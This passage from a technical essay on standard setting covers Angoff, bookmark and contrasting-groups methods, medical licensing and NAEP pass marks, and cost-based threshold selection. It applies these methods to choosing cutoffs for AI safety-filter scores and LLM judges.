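The choice of probability can therefore change the pass mark substantially. If the panellists had left their markers in place and the Council had used 50%, the final pass mark would have dropped from 0.74 to 0.03. Panellists told to use 50% could in theory cancel the change by moving their markers to harder questions, but they would have to judge the difference between a 50% and a 67% chance accurately, and gaps in difficulty between neighbouring questions usually prevent an exact match. The Council chose 67% because it wanted a probability above one half, other testing programmes use 67%, and panellists find it easy to understand.

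Panellists placed their first markers alone, over three hours. The Council took the median pass mark in each subpanel and averaged the two medians. It then showed everyone the average and the share of recent candidates who would have failed at that mark. After a discussion, the panellists judged again.

| | Subpanel 1: pass mark (standard deviation) | Subpanel 2: pass mark (standard deviation) | Whole panel | Canadian graduates failing at first attempt | All candidates failing |
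|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.70 (0.53) | 0.47 (0.47) | 0.58 | 3.7% | 22.4% |
| Round 2 | 0.71 (0.16) | 0.77 (0.16) | 0.74 | 8.3% | 30.7% |

The standard error of a pass mark estimates how much the mark would vary if many similar panels repeated the work. The Council's figures match the usual formula for a median, 1.25 × standard deviation / √(number of panellists). For the first subpanel of 12, the formula gives 0.19 in round 1 and 0.06 in round 2.

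Round 1 is probably a better guide than round 2 to what a fresh panel would do, because panellists judged independently in round 1. The two subpanels differed by 0.23 in that round. The Medical Council of Canada treats their close agreement in round 2 as evidence that another panel would reach a similar result, but this evidence is weakened because the subpanels had by then seen and discussed each other's results. The whole panel's pass mark rose by 0.16 between rounds, more than twice the final standard error of either subpanel.

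The feedback may explain the rise. The first pass mark would have failed 3.7% of Canadian graduates, compared with failure rates of 5.7% to 6.9% in the three previous years. The panellists had also stated the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, a check called the Hofstee method. In the first round, their lowest acceptable failure rate averaged 6%, so the 3.7% resulting from their markers was below their own limit. In the second round, the Hofstee calculation gave the same pass mark as the markers, 0.74. This match is reassuring evidence that the panellists were consistent, though the same people supplied both answers after seeing the same feedback.

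### Estimating chances, or sorting real candidates

In the Angoff method, which dates from 1971, each panellist estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing people who work with AI assistants, write the pass mark as

C = Σᵢ p̄ᵢ,

where p̄ᵢ is the panel's mean estimate for question i. If the estimates are right, the sum is the average score of borderline candidates. In modified versions of the method, panellists revise their estimates over several rounds. The workload is heavy: as the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017) points out, a test with 100 questions and three pass marks requires 300 estimates from every panellist in each round.

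The Angoff and bookmark methods rely on an imagined candidate. In the contrasting-groups method, experts instead sort real candidates into competent and not competent, using what they know of the candidates' work and without seeing test scores. The pass mark is the score where the two groups' distributions cross. In the borderline-group method, experts pick out only the candidates who seem to be on the line between competent and not competent, and the pass mark is their median score.

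### How accurately panels judge

The Angoff method works only if people can predict how borderline candidates will perform. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) tested this by asking 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers should have had an advantage because they knew the pupils. They predicted the results of the whole group better than those of the borderline pupils, but Impara and Plake considered neither set of estimates very accurate.

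Random errors largely cancel when the panel adds up such estimates, but consistent errors don't. If a panel overestimates a borderline pupil's chances by 5 percentage points on every question, the pass mark on a 50-question test is 2.5 questions too high. In *Standard-Setting*, Impara and Plake (1997) found that teachers judged the relative difficulty of questions very well but couldn't accurately estimate absolute difficulty. That favours the bookmark method, which uses exam data to order the questions by difficulty. Panellists still have to judge a borderline pupil's absolute chance of answering correctly, but only for questions near the marker.

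Panellists also differ in how strict they are. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, had ten faculty members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates make Angoff estimates for a 120-question exam. Their individual pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%. The standard error of the panel's average is

√(V₁/J + V₂/(J × I)),

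where J is the number of judges and I the number of questions. V₁ is the variance in the judges' overall strictness, and V₂ is the variance from their disagreements about particular questions. With V₁ = 52.64 and V₂ = 209.50, the standard error was 2.33 percentage points. Almost all of it came from V₁, so adding questions would hardly help. By the same formula, a standard error of 1 point would require about 54 judges.

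The choice of method also affects the pass mark. Kassab and colleagues got a pass mark of 64.7% with the Angoff method, and 21 of 73 students failed. The Cohen method, which derives the pass mark from the scores of the strongest students, gave 68.2%, and 26 failed. Both pass marks had been lowered by about 4.5 points to give students the benefit of measurement error. No panellist judged that deduction, yet it changed the pass mark by more than the choice of method did.

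### The dispute over the US national test

Critics of standard setting have focused on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures how groups of US school students perform. In 1990 its Governing Board began to define three levels, called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Panels then used a modified Angoff method to place these levels on the score scale.

The 1992 panellists disagreed considerably. In mathematics, the standard deviation of their final pass marks ranged from 12.7 to 18.5 points, on a scale where students in the same grade have a standard deviation of about 40. In reading, discussion narrowed the spread for five of the nine pass marks and widened it for the other four. The average of a panel's marks varies less than the individual marks do. With 20 panellists, a standard deviation of 14 would give the average a standard error of about 3. A more serious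 problem was that panellists set different pass marks for easy and hard questions, and for multiple-choice and written answers.

Outside evaluators soon objected. *Educational Achievement Standards* (1993), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, identified flaws in the Board's 1990 procedure. *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (Shepard, Glaser and colleagues, 1993) reported four field studies of the 1992 levels, each with more than 1,000 students, and concluded that the levels were "unreasonably high". According to Education Week (1993), the researchers compared NAEP results with teachers' ratings and other tests. In all but one comparison, more students reached the levels on the other measure than on NAEP. Shepard and colleagues advised the Board to abandon the Angoff method and to stop reporting the 1992 results by level, but other testing experts called their analysis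 flawed.

The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) called the process "fundamentally flawed" and repeated an earlier finding that estimating a borderline student's chances was nearly impossible. It also reported that, in science in 1996, the grade 8 panellists doubted that they shared the same idea of the levels. A committee of the Board then looked at results from other tests and recommended changing seven of the nine pass marks, without documenting how it had decided. The National Research Council took this as a sign that the Board no longer trusted the method.

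The defenders have a reasonable answer to the complaint that the levels are too high. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) describes the levels as judgements of what is good enough "relative to aspirational goals". If the Board meant to set a demanding standard, it isn't an error that fewer students reach it than do well on other tests. The Board also points to the large number of teachers, curriculum specialists, business leaders and members of the public who took part.

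This doesn't answer the complaint about question types. A panel that applied the intended standard consistently would have put the line in about the same place for easy and hard questions, however demanding the standard was. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2017) accepts part of each side's case. The reviewers found the 1992 procedures well documented and in line with the knowledge of the time, but noted that the Board had published results without resolving the inconsistencies. They advised against setting new pass marks for the time being, because that would interrupt the record of trends. By then the levels had been in use for about 25 years, officially still on a trial basis.

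### Treating responses as examinees

The safety cutoffs described so far came from training labels, presets or percentiles of scores. An operator could instead use a panel, because a scored response is much like an examinee in that people can judge it by reading it and it also has a numerical score. Responses are much easier to study than medical graduates, because an operator can collect thousands of them, show the same ones to several panels and rescore them whenever necessary.

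Preparation would follow the medical example. A small group first describes the borderline response for each kind of harm. For lock-picking, this might be a response that explains why a type of lock is weak without giving steps for opening one. The panellists then discuss the description and practise on responses that won't count towards the result.

For the contrasting-groups method, they sort responses into harmful and harmless without seeing any scores. The running example has two bell curves of scores, centred on 0 for harmless responses and on 2 for harmful ones. If the panel's groups are of equal size, the curves cross where

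e^(−c²/2) = e^(−(c − 2)²/2),

which gives c = 1.0. That is the cutoff used in the earlier table. With 100 responses in each group, the sampling error is small. The crossing point is the midpoint between the two means, and its standard error is ½ × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.07. This doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of panellists, which the operator can estimate by having a second panel sort the same responses.

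The crossing point of 1.0 depends on the choice to make the two groups equal in size. If the groups have the sizes found in traffic, 200 harmful and 9,800 harmless, the harmless curve is much taller and the crossing point moves to 1 + ln(49)/2, or about 2.95. That cutoff produces the fewest total errors, but it catches only about 34 of the 200 harmful responses. The panel's sorting is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether 1.0, 2.95 or some other value is right. That depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the panel hasn't judged.

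A random sample of 200 responses from this traffic would contain only about four harmful ones, so an operator will want to include extra high-scoring responses. This distorts both distributions, since the harmful responses that scored low will be under-represented. The operator can correct the distortion by recording each response's probability of entering the sample and weighting the response by the inverse of that probability. If the operator sampled high-scoring responses ten times as often as the rest, each would count one-tenth as much.

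In the borderline-group method, panellists pick out the responses they would place exactly on the line, and the cutoff is their median score. This avoids the question of group sizes. If the panellists choose nine responses that score −0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 and 3.0, the cutoff is 1.1. The main danger is that panellists use "borderline" for responses they don't understand, such as technical answers about chemistry. A separate "can't judge" option would reduce that danger.

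A panel could also use this method to test the zero cutoff in Safe RLHF, which is based on an imagined borderline response. The panel could select real borderline responses about medicines and real borderline insults. If the medicine responses had a median cost score of 1.5 and the insults −0.8, a cutoff of zero would be too strict for medicines and too lenient for insults.

### An ordered booklet

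To adapt the bookmark method, an operator arranges responses by score, from lowest to highest. Each panellist reads them in order and marks the point where they become harmful. The score at that point is the panellist's cutoff, and the panel's cutoff is the median of these scores.

The panel's instructions have to state how likely harm must be at the marker. For a booklet with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses drawn from the running example, the log-odds that a response with score c is harmful are 2c − 2. These are zero at c = 1.0, so a panellist who judges accurately and looks for a 50% chance of harm puts the marker there. One who looks for a two-thirds chance needs log-odds of ln 2 and puts the marker at about 1.35. The shift is half of ln 2 because the log-odds rise by 2 for each point of score. In the Rasch model, the shift is the full ln 2. It would also be ln 2 on a Safe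 RLHF cost model, provided the model predicts labels accurately, because a response with cost C has a σ(C) chance of being labelled "harmful".

Exam booklets order questions by how candidates performed, but a booklet of responses uses the order given by the scorer whose cutoff is being set. When the scorer makes mistakes, harmful and harmless responses are mixed together, and no single marker separates them. Among the five responses used earlier to illustrate AUROC, the order was harmless, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, so a marker could reasonably go before the third or before the fifth. The order may also persuade panellists that later responses must be worse. The contrasting-groups method avoids this influence because panellists sort responses without seeing scores, so it is the better main method, with the booklet as a useful check.

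### A rubric with five checks

The Angoff method needs separate items, which most safety scorers don't have. It does suit an LLM judge that answers a list of yes-or-no checks and reports how many apply. Suppose the panel estimates how often the judge would answer "yes" for a borderline response:

| Check | Panel's mean estimate |
|---|---|
| Concerns an illegal or dangerous act | 0.8 |
| Names specific tools or materials | 0.6 |
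| Gives steps in order | 0.5 |
| Includes quantities or settings | 0.3 |
| Explains how to avoid detection | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.4 |

The cutoff is 2.4 checks, but the judge can only report whole numbers, so the system blocks responses that meet three or more. Rounding makes this result robust. If ten panellists' individual sums have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.19, and any value within two standard errors of 2.4 still gives a cutoff of three. A sum of 2.0 would be much less secure, because a small change could determine whether the cutoff is two or three.

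The panel's estimates have to match how the judge marks responses. If the judge answers "yes" 15 percentage points more often on every check than the panel expects, borderline responses average 3.15 "yes" answers, and the matching cutoff is four. It would be better to measure the judge's marking than to estimate it, given how poorly the teachers predicted their own pupils' results. An operator who has collected real borderline responses can run the judge on them and count the "yes" answers.

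Adding up checks also treats them as interchangeable. A response that includes exact quantities and explains how to avoid detection, but meets no other check, scores 2 and passes. Peh and colleagues' own grading scheme caps the grade after a serious failure instead of subtracting points. An operator could likewise block any response that meets a particularly serious check, whatever its total score.

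### When panellists disagree about harm

People who judge harm may have much less in common than doctors on a licensing panel, who have broadly similar training and a fairly clear idea of the job. In the Safe RLHF work, trained annotators agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time, and the reason for their disagreement matters a great deal.

Suppose annotators share the same line and disagree only because of random error, with each judging an item correctly with probability q. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.665, which gives q = 0.79. The majority of nine such annotators would be right about 97% of the time, so a panel would solve the problem. But if the annotators hold different views of what is harmful, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of how divided they are.

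*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looks at the marking of Thai bar exam essays and separates contested marks from the rest. On the twelve uncontested marks, the three human examiners' averages were close together, between 5.5 and 6.3. On three contested marks for one question, one examiner gave between 1 and 2, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. The average would be about 5, which is outside the range any of them gave. An average cutoff for safety scores could hide a similar split, so the operator should compare the experts' individual cutoffs for each topic before combining them.

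Panelists' judgements may also differ by the group they belong to. For the 1996 NAEP science levels, the National Research Council found that members of the public set stricter pass marks than educators did. In earlier subjects, judgements had differed little between these groups, or by gender, ethnicity or region. Those earlier results offer only limited reassurance about harm, because a person's background is more obviously relevant to judging whether an insult is harmful than to judging whether a pupil understands fractions.

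Choosing a panel's composition can in effect decide its verdict. Suppose 20% of one group and 70% of another consider a certain kind of insult harmful. On a panel drawn equally from both, 45% would call it harmful on average, and a majority vote would allow it. If three-quarters of the panel came from the second group, the average would be 57.5%, and a majority vote would classify the insult as harmful.

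The professional standards that Cizek and colleagues quote call for a "sufficiently large and representative group of judges". That wording doesn't specify whether a harm panel should represent the general public, the product's users or the people a response might hurt. The Canadian design can't answer this question, because its two subpanels are matched, which hides any difference between groups. An operator who wants to find such differences should also form a separate subpanel from each group and compare their cutoffs. In the running example, if one subpanel chose 1.0 and another chose 0.5, the first cutoff would block 1,723 responses per 10,000 and the second about 3,210. Someone with authority over the policy would then have to choose between them and give reasons.

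Panellists should see figures like these between rounds, as the Canadian doctors saw failure rates. However, the figures could lead them to raise a cutoff only because it blocks too much traffic, and the cutoff would then no longer reflect their view of harm. The professional standards also state that examiners should not adjust a licensing pass mark to control how many people pass. Keeping the first-round cutoffs on file would at least show how much the panellists changed them after seeing the figures.

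### Language models as panellists

Panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to try LLMs as judges. Kassab and colleagues gave five LLMs the same training slides, exam questions with answers, and data on students' past grades that they gave their ten faculty judges. The average pass mark was 68.9% for the LLMs and 69.1% for the faculty. After the deduction for measurement error, the same students passed under both panels' marks. The LLMs also varied less in strictness, so their panel had a standard error of 1.28 points, compared with 2.33 for the faculty panel, which was twice the size.

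The match is less informative than it seems. The combined standard error for the difference between the panels is about 2.7 points, so chance could easily have produced either a near-perfect match or a gap of several points. Kassab and colleagues ran each LLM only once, and they acknowledge that the shared grade data may have drawn both panels towards the same answer. They also caution that LLMs may agree because their training and design are similar. Judgments from five similar models aren't independent, and the standard error doesn't account for errors they all share.

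The LLMs also defined the borderline candidate differently. One model identified such students by their grades, another by the mistakes they would make, and a third used only the difficulty of the questions. Having a model act as the candidate doesn't seem to be a good alternative. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tested more than 20 models instructed to answer questions as weak, average or strong candidates. Their results didn't consistently match the assigned level, and the most capable models were particularly bad at performing below their own ability.

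Other studies give reasons to check how strict LLM panellists are. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compares four LLMs with an expert panel on simulated counselling sessions. All four gave higher overall scores than the experts, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on average, although one, Claude Opus 4.8, nearly matched the panel on two narrower scales. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out that two human raters can correlate equally well with a reference and still differ in how harshly they mark. This difference matters more than the correlation when setting a cutoff.

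Using an LLM panel for safety scores carries a further risk, because the scorer is often a language model too and may share the panel's blind spots. If both miss the same kind of coded threat, the panel will put those responses in the harmless group and the low scores will look correct. It is safer to use LLMs to search large volumes of traffic for possible borderline responses, so that human panellists spend their time on the cases that determine the cutoff. The operator should also give the human panellists a random sample of the responses that the LLMs classified as clearly harmless, since only those can reveal what the LLMs missed.

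## Choosing a cutoff from the costs of errors

In the running example, a panel's sorting of responses was compatible with a cutoff of either 1.0 or 2.95. To choose between such values, an operator has to decide how much worse it is to let a harmful response through than to block a harmless one.

Doctors also have to choose cutoffs for tests that return a number. The results of sick and healthy people overlap, so any cutoff will misclassify some of them. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) proposed using decision theory to choose cutoffs for such tests. They noted that the choice depends on whether the physician is concerned with health, money or the information the test provides.

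### The treatment threshold

Doctors often treat a disease without being sure the patient has it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. Doctors want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment is toxic.

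The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for this judgement in 1975, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out. Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. If the patient has it, treatment brings a benefit B compared with no treatment. If not, treatment does harm H. Treating is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + B/H).

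For a safety filter, treating corresponds to blocking. B is what the operator gains by blocking a harmful response, which is also the cost of missing it, and H is the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, then B/H = k, and the system should block when

p > 1 / (1 + k).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should block when the probability of harm is above 50%. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff should be 20%, and if it is 20 times as bad, 4.8%.

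The cost of a miss is only the damage that blocking would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents some heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad and the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, if a response does 100 times as much damage as a wrongful block, but four out of five blocked users would find the same information elsewhere, blocking prevents only a fifth of that damage, so k is 20.

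Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same consequences twice, once in the probability and once in the cost. This could easily happen with safety labels. If annotators mark a response as harmful only when they expect someone to get hurt, p already includes the chance of injury. The operator should then base k on how bad the injury would be, without discounting it again for the chance that nobody gets hurt.

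### Asking for the cost ratio

Few people can state k when asked directly. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg suggest asking a doctor how many patients they would biopsy to find one cancer (*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests*, 2016). A urologist who would biopsy at most ten men to find one aggressive prostate cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so k is 9 and the threshold is 10%.

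They also describe how a urologist might justify a range of thresholds from 5% to 20%. About 5% of 70-year-old men have such a cancer, and nobody proposes a biopsy for nearly every 70-year-old. The biopsy causes an infection in around 4% of patients, so the risk of cancer should be higher than that. At the other end, the urologist can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%.

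An operator could show people a typical harmful response and several harmless ones that the filter might block, and ask how many harmless ones they would give up to stop the harmful one. The answers will probably vary by topic, since wrongly blocking a question about a drug overdose can do more damage than wrongly blocking a joke.

An unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer both harm the patient, so the patient's own preferences carry a lot of weight. With a safety filter, a false alarm harms the user, but a missed threat or fraud usually harms someone else. Asking only users would therefore tend to make k too low, and asking only potential victims would tend to make it too high.

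### From a cost ratio to a score

To apply the 1/(1+k) rule directly, an operator needs a calibrated probability for each response, which takes separate work to obtain. The operator can instead find the same cutoff from error rates, without converting scores to probabilities.

The likelihood ratio at a score is how common that score is among harmful responses divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Multiplying it by the odds of harm in the whole traffic gives the odds of harm at that score. The threshold 1/(1+k) corresponds to odds of 1 to k, so the cutoff belongs where

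likelihood ratio = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × k).

The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Lowering the cutoff slightly catches a few more harmful responses but also flags a few more harmless ones, and the slope measures this trade-off. The trade-off is favourable at first but worsens as the cutoff falls. The formula gives the cutoff at which catching one more harmful response adds exactly k false alarms.

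In the running example, with 200 harmful and 9,800 harmless responses, suppose that k is 20. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff should be 49/20, or 2.45. For the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at score c is e^(2c − 2), so the cutoff is

c = 1 + ½ × ln(49/k) = 1 + ½ × ln(2.45) = 1.448.

The cutoff isn't very sensitive to k. Doubling k to 40 lowers it by only 0.35. Changing the prevalence has the same kind of effect. If only 20 responses in 10,000 were harmful, the cutoff for k = 20 would rise to 2.61.

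Real scores rarely follow bell curves, but an operator can try every possible cutoff on the threshold-setting sample, add up k for each miss and 1 for each false alarm, and keep the cutoff with the lowest total. The sample needs weights if it contains a larger share of harmful responses than the traffic does. With k = 20 and an unweighted sample that is half harmful, the best cutoff in that sample is −0.50, which would block 69% of harmless responses in real traffic. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the same point about medical studies that recruit a disproportionate number of patients with the disease.

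### The cost ratio hidden in Youden's index

Researchers often choose a cutoff without mentioning costs, by finding the highest value of Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

Medical papers write J as sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the running example, J is highest at a cutoff of 1.0, where it equals 0.841 − 0.159, or 0.68.

The index looks neutral because it gives the two rates equal weight. Youden's original article of 1950 stated that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half of the people tested have the disease. J reaches its maximum where the likelihood ratio is 1. Putting 1 into the formula for the cutoff gives

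k = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

At a prevalence of 2%, k is 49, so an operator who uses Youden's index by default assumes, probably without knowing it, that one missed harmful response is as bad as 49 wrongful blocks. If prevalence fell to 0.2%, the index would still give a cutoff of 1.0, but k would rise to 499.

Smits illustrates the problem with two invented groups of 120 people, tested with the same sensitivity and specificity. In the first group 25% have the disease, and in the second 75% do. If both errors are equally bad, the best cutoff is 3 in the first group and 2 in the second. Maximizing Youden's index gives a cutoff of 2 in both. This is equivalent to counting a missed patient as three times as bad as a false alarm in the first group, but only a third as bad in the second. Smits points out that it would be strange for an oncologist to care more about missing lung cancer in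 women than in men just because fewer women have it.

Smits accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The same defence might work for a filter that sends responses to a slower and more careful model, because a false alarm only uses some computing time and adds a short delay. The defence is much weaker for a filter that blocks responses.

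Another way to avoid discussing costs is to fix the false-positive rate, for example at 1%. In the running example, this requires a cutoff of 2.326. The table compares this cutoff with the other two, counting each false positive as 1 and each miss as 20.

| How the operator chose the cutoff | Cutoff | Harmful responses caught | Harmful responses missed | False alarms | Total cost at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
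| Youden's index | 1.0 | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 2,195 |
| Cost ratio of 20 | 1.448 | 142 | 58 | 723 | 1,883 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 2.326 | 74 | 126 | 98 | 2,618 |

With no filter, the cost would be 200 × 20, or 4,000, so all three cutoffs are better than no filter. The 1% cutoff has the highest cost of the three because it misses nearly two-thirds of the harmful responses. It would be the right choice only if a miss were about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A blood test for Alzheimer's disease involves the same trade-off. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease* set a cutoff to keep specificity at 95% among people without symptoms. At that cutoff, the test found only 46% of those who had the protein deposits it was meant to detect.

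The differences between rows show how precisely k must be known. Raising the cutoff from 1.0 to 1.448 avoids 832 false alarms but misses 26 more harmful responses, or about 32 false alarms avoided per extra miss. Raising it again to 2.326 avoids another 625 false alarms but misses 68 more harmful responses, or about 9 per miss. If these three cutoffs were the only options, 1.448 would be best for any k between about 9 and 32. Smits goes further and holds that it's enough to know which error is more important to avoid. That seems too little here, because "a miss is worse than a false alarm" is true for every k above 1, which allows any cutoff below 2.95.

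### Net benefit, and what to do when people disagree

Total cost is a convenient measure once everyone has accepted a value of k. When they haven't, medical researchers often use net benefit, which expresses both kinds of error in units of correct detections:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × (p_t / (1 − p_t)).

N is the number of people tested and p_t is the treatment threshold. The last factor equals 1/k, so each false alarm cancels 1/k of a correct detection.

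Vickers and colleagues calculate net benefit for an imagined study of 100 men with suspicious blood tests, of whom 25 have an aggressive prostate cancer. Doctors could biopsy all of them, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker, which would find 22 of the cancers. With a threshold of 10%, k is 9. The net benefit is 25% − 75%/9 = 16.7% if everyone has a biopsy and 22% − 50%/9 = 16.4% if only those who test positive do. Using the marker would therefore be slightly worse than biopsying everyone. It avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses 3 cancers, or about 8 biopsies avoided per missed cancer, which isn't enough for a doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

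A doctor with a threshold of 20% would reach the opposite conclusion. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a chart that shows such differences, called a decision curve, and used it to compare models that predict how far a prostate cancer has spread. The chart plots net benefit against the treatment threshold, with one line for each test or model, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. Readers can find their own threshold and see which line is highest there.

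The same calculation works for all three cutoffs in the running example. At k = 20, the cutoff of 1.448 has a net benefit of 142/10,000 − 723/10,000 × 1/20, or 0.0106, which is equivalent to catching 106 harmful responses in 10,000 with no false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 responses for other values of k. Blocking nothing always has a net benefit of 0.

| k | Treatment threshold | Cutoff 1.0 | Cutoff 1.448 | Cutoff 2.326 | Block everything |
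|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | −143 | −3 | 54 | −1,760 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 13 | 70 | 64 | −780 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 90 | 106 | 69 | −290 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 137 | 128 | 72 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 152 | 135 | 73 | 102 |

Suppose a product manager thinks k should be 10 and a safety researcher thinks it should be 30. Both should prefer the 1.448 cutoff to the other two, so they can agree on it without agreeing on k. If one thought k should be 5 and the other 50, they would need different cutoffs. The table shows that if k is 5, the Youden cutoff is considerably worse than having no filter, while if k is 50, the 1.448 cutoff is only slightly worse than the best one.

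### Why the best cutoff in a small sample looks too good

All these calculations use the error rates at each cutoff, which the operator has to estimate from a threshold-setting sample. Choosing the cutoff that did best in that sample introduces a bias. Every cutoff's measured performance is partly luck, and the one with the best result is likely to have had more luck than the others, so it will probably do worse on new data than it did in the sample.

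Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form on which higher scores suggest depression. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated the pool as the whole population. A cutoff of 8 had the highest Youden's index in this population, with 80.4% sensitivity and 82.0% specificity. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and found the best cutoff in each sample.

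| People in each sample | Average overstatement of sensitivity (percentage points) | Range of "best" cutoffs | Samples that chose 7, 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 2 to 21 | 45% |
| 200 | 4.9 | not given | not given |
| 500 | 2.2 | not given | not given |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 5 to 11 | 79% |

A researcher with 100 participants could therefore have recommended almost any cutoff, even though every sample came from the same population. Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value at every sample size, but sensitivity did not, because a sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression and each one changes the measured sensitivity by about ten points. When Levis and colleagues applied the fixed cutoff of 8 to every sample, the average sensitivity and specificity were close to their true values even in the small samples.

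Such small studies are common. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires. The median study had 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended the new cutoff for the population they studied. The resampling shows that chance alone can produce such results, though researchers often attribute them to differences between groups of patients.

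For safety scores, the number of harmful items in the sample matters most. A random sample of 1,000 responses at 2% prevalence has only about 20 harmful items. A PHQ-9 sample of 200 people had about as many cases, and sensitivity there was overstated by about 5 points. Choosing the cutoff with the lowest total cost instead of the highest Youden's index doesn't remove this bias, because it also selects the best result from noisy estimates.

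The simplest remedy is to choose the cutoff on one set of labelled responses and measure its error rates on another. If labels are scarce, an operator can use cross-validation, which involves dividing the sample into ten parts, choosing a cutoff on nine of them, testing it on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been used for testing. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, found in simulations that repeated ten-part cross-validation was the best way to correct decision curves for this kind of optimism. Levis and colleagues also recommend publishing results for every cutoff, which lets readers with a different k choose their own cutoff.

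### Two cutoffs for an Alzheimer's blood test

A single cutoff treats a response just above it the same as one far above it. If a more accurate but expensive check exists, it makes sense to reserve it for uncertain cases. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for this situation. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and orders the test only if it is in between.

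Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease now work this way. They measure p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises when another protein, amyloid, builds up in the brain. Doctors need to confirm the amyloid before prescribing the new drugs that remove it. A brain scan or a spinal fluid sample can do that, but both are costly. They are also in short supply, even in some rich countries (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Cut‐points and gray zones*).

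In *A two-step workflow based on plasma p-tau217 to screen for amyloid β*, Brum, Cullen and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on 348 patients with mild cognitive impairment. They combined p-tau217 with age and a genetic risk factor to estimate each patient's probability of having amyloid. They set the lower cutoff for high sensitivity and the upper one for high specificity, and assumed that everyone between the two cutoffs would have a spinal-fluid test.

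| Sensitivity at the lower cutoff and specificity at the upper one | Patients in the middle zone | Correct results overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% | 88.2% |
| 95% | 29.0% | 90.5% |
| 97.5% | 41.1% | about 92% |

Stricter cutoffs improve accuracy but require a growing number of spinal taps. Going from the first row to the second sends 54 more patients for the test and corrects about eight results. Widening the zone further could never bring the accuracy to 100%, because the second test is also sometimes wrong. In the middle row, about one in seven of its results disagreed with the brain scan.

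*Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 Cutoffs for Amyloid Pathology and Kidney Function* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one cutoff with two among 2,571 people in South Korea. A single cutoff of 0.44 picograms per millilitre classified 91% of them correctly. Two cutoffs, at 0.40 and 0.75, were right for 95%, excluding the 18.7% of people whose results fell between them. Counting everyone, the blood test with two cutoffs gave a correct answer to only about 77%, so any gain over the single cutoff would have to come from scanning the people in the middle zone.

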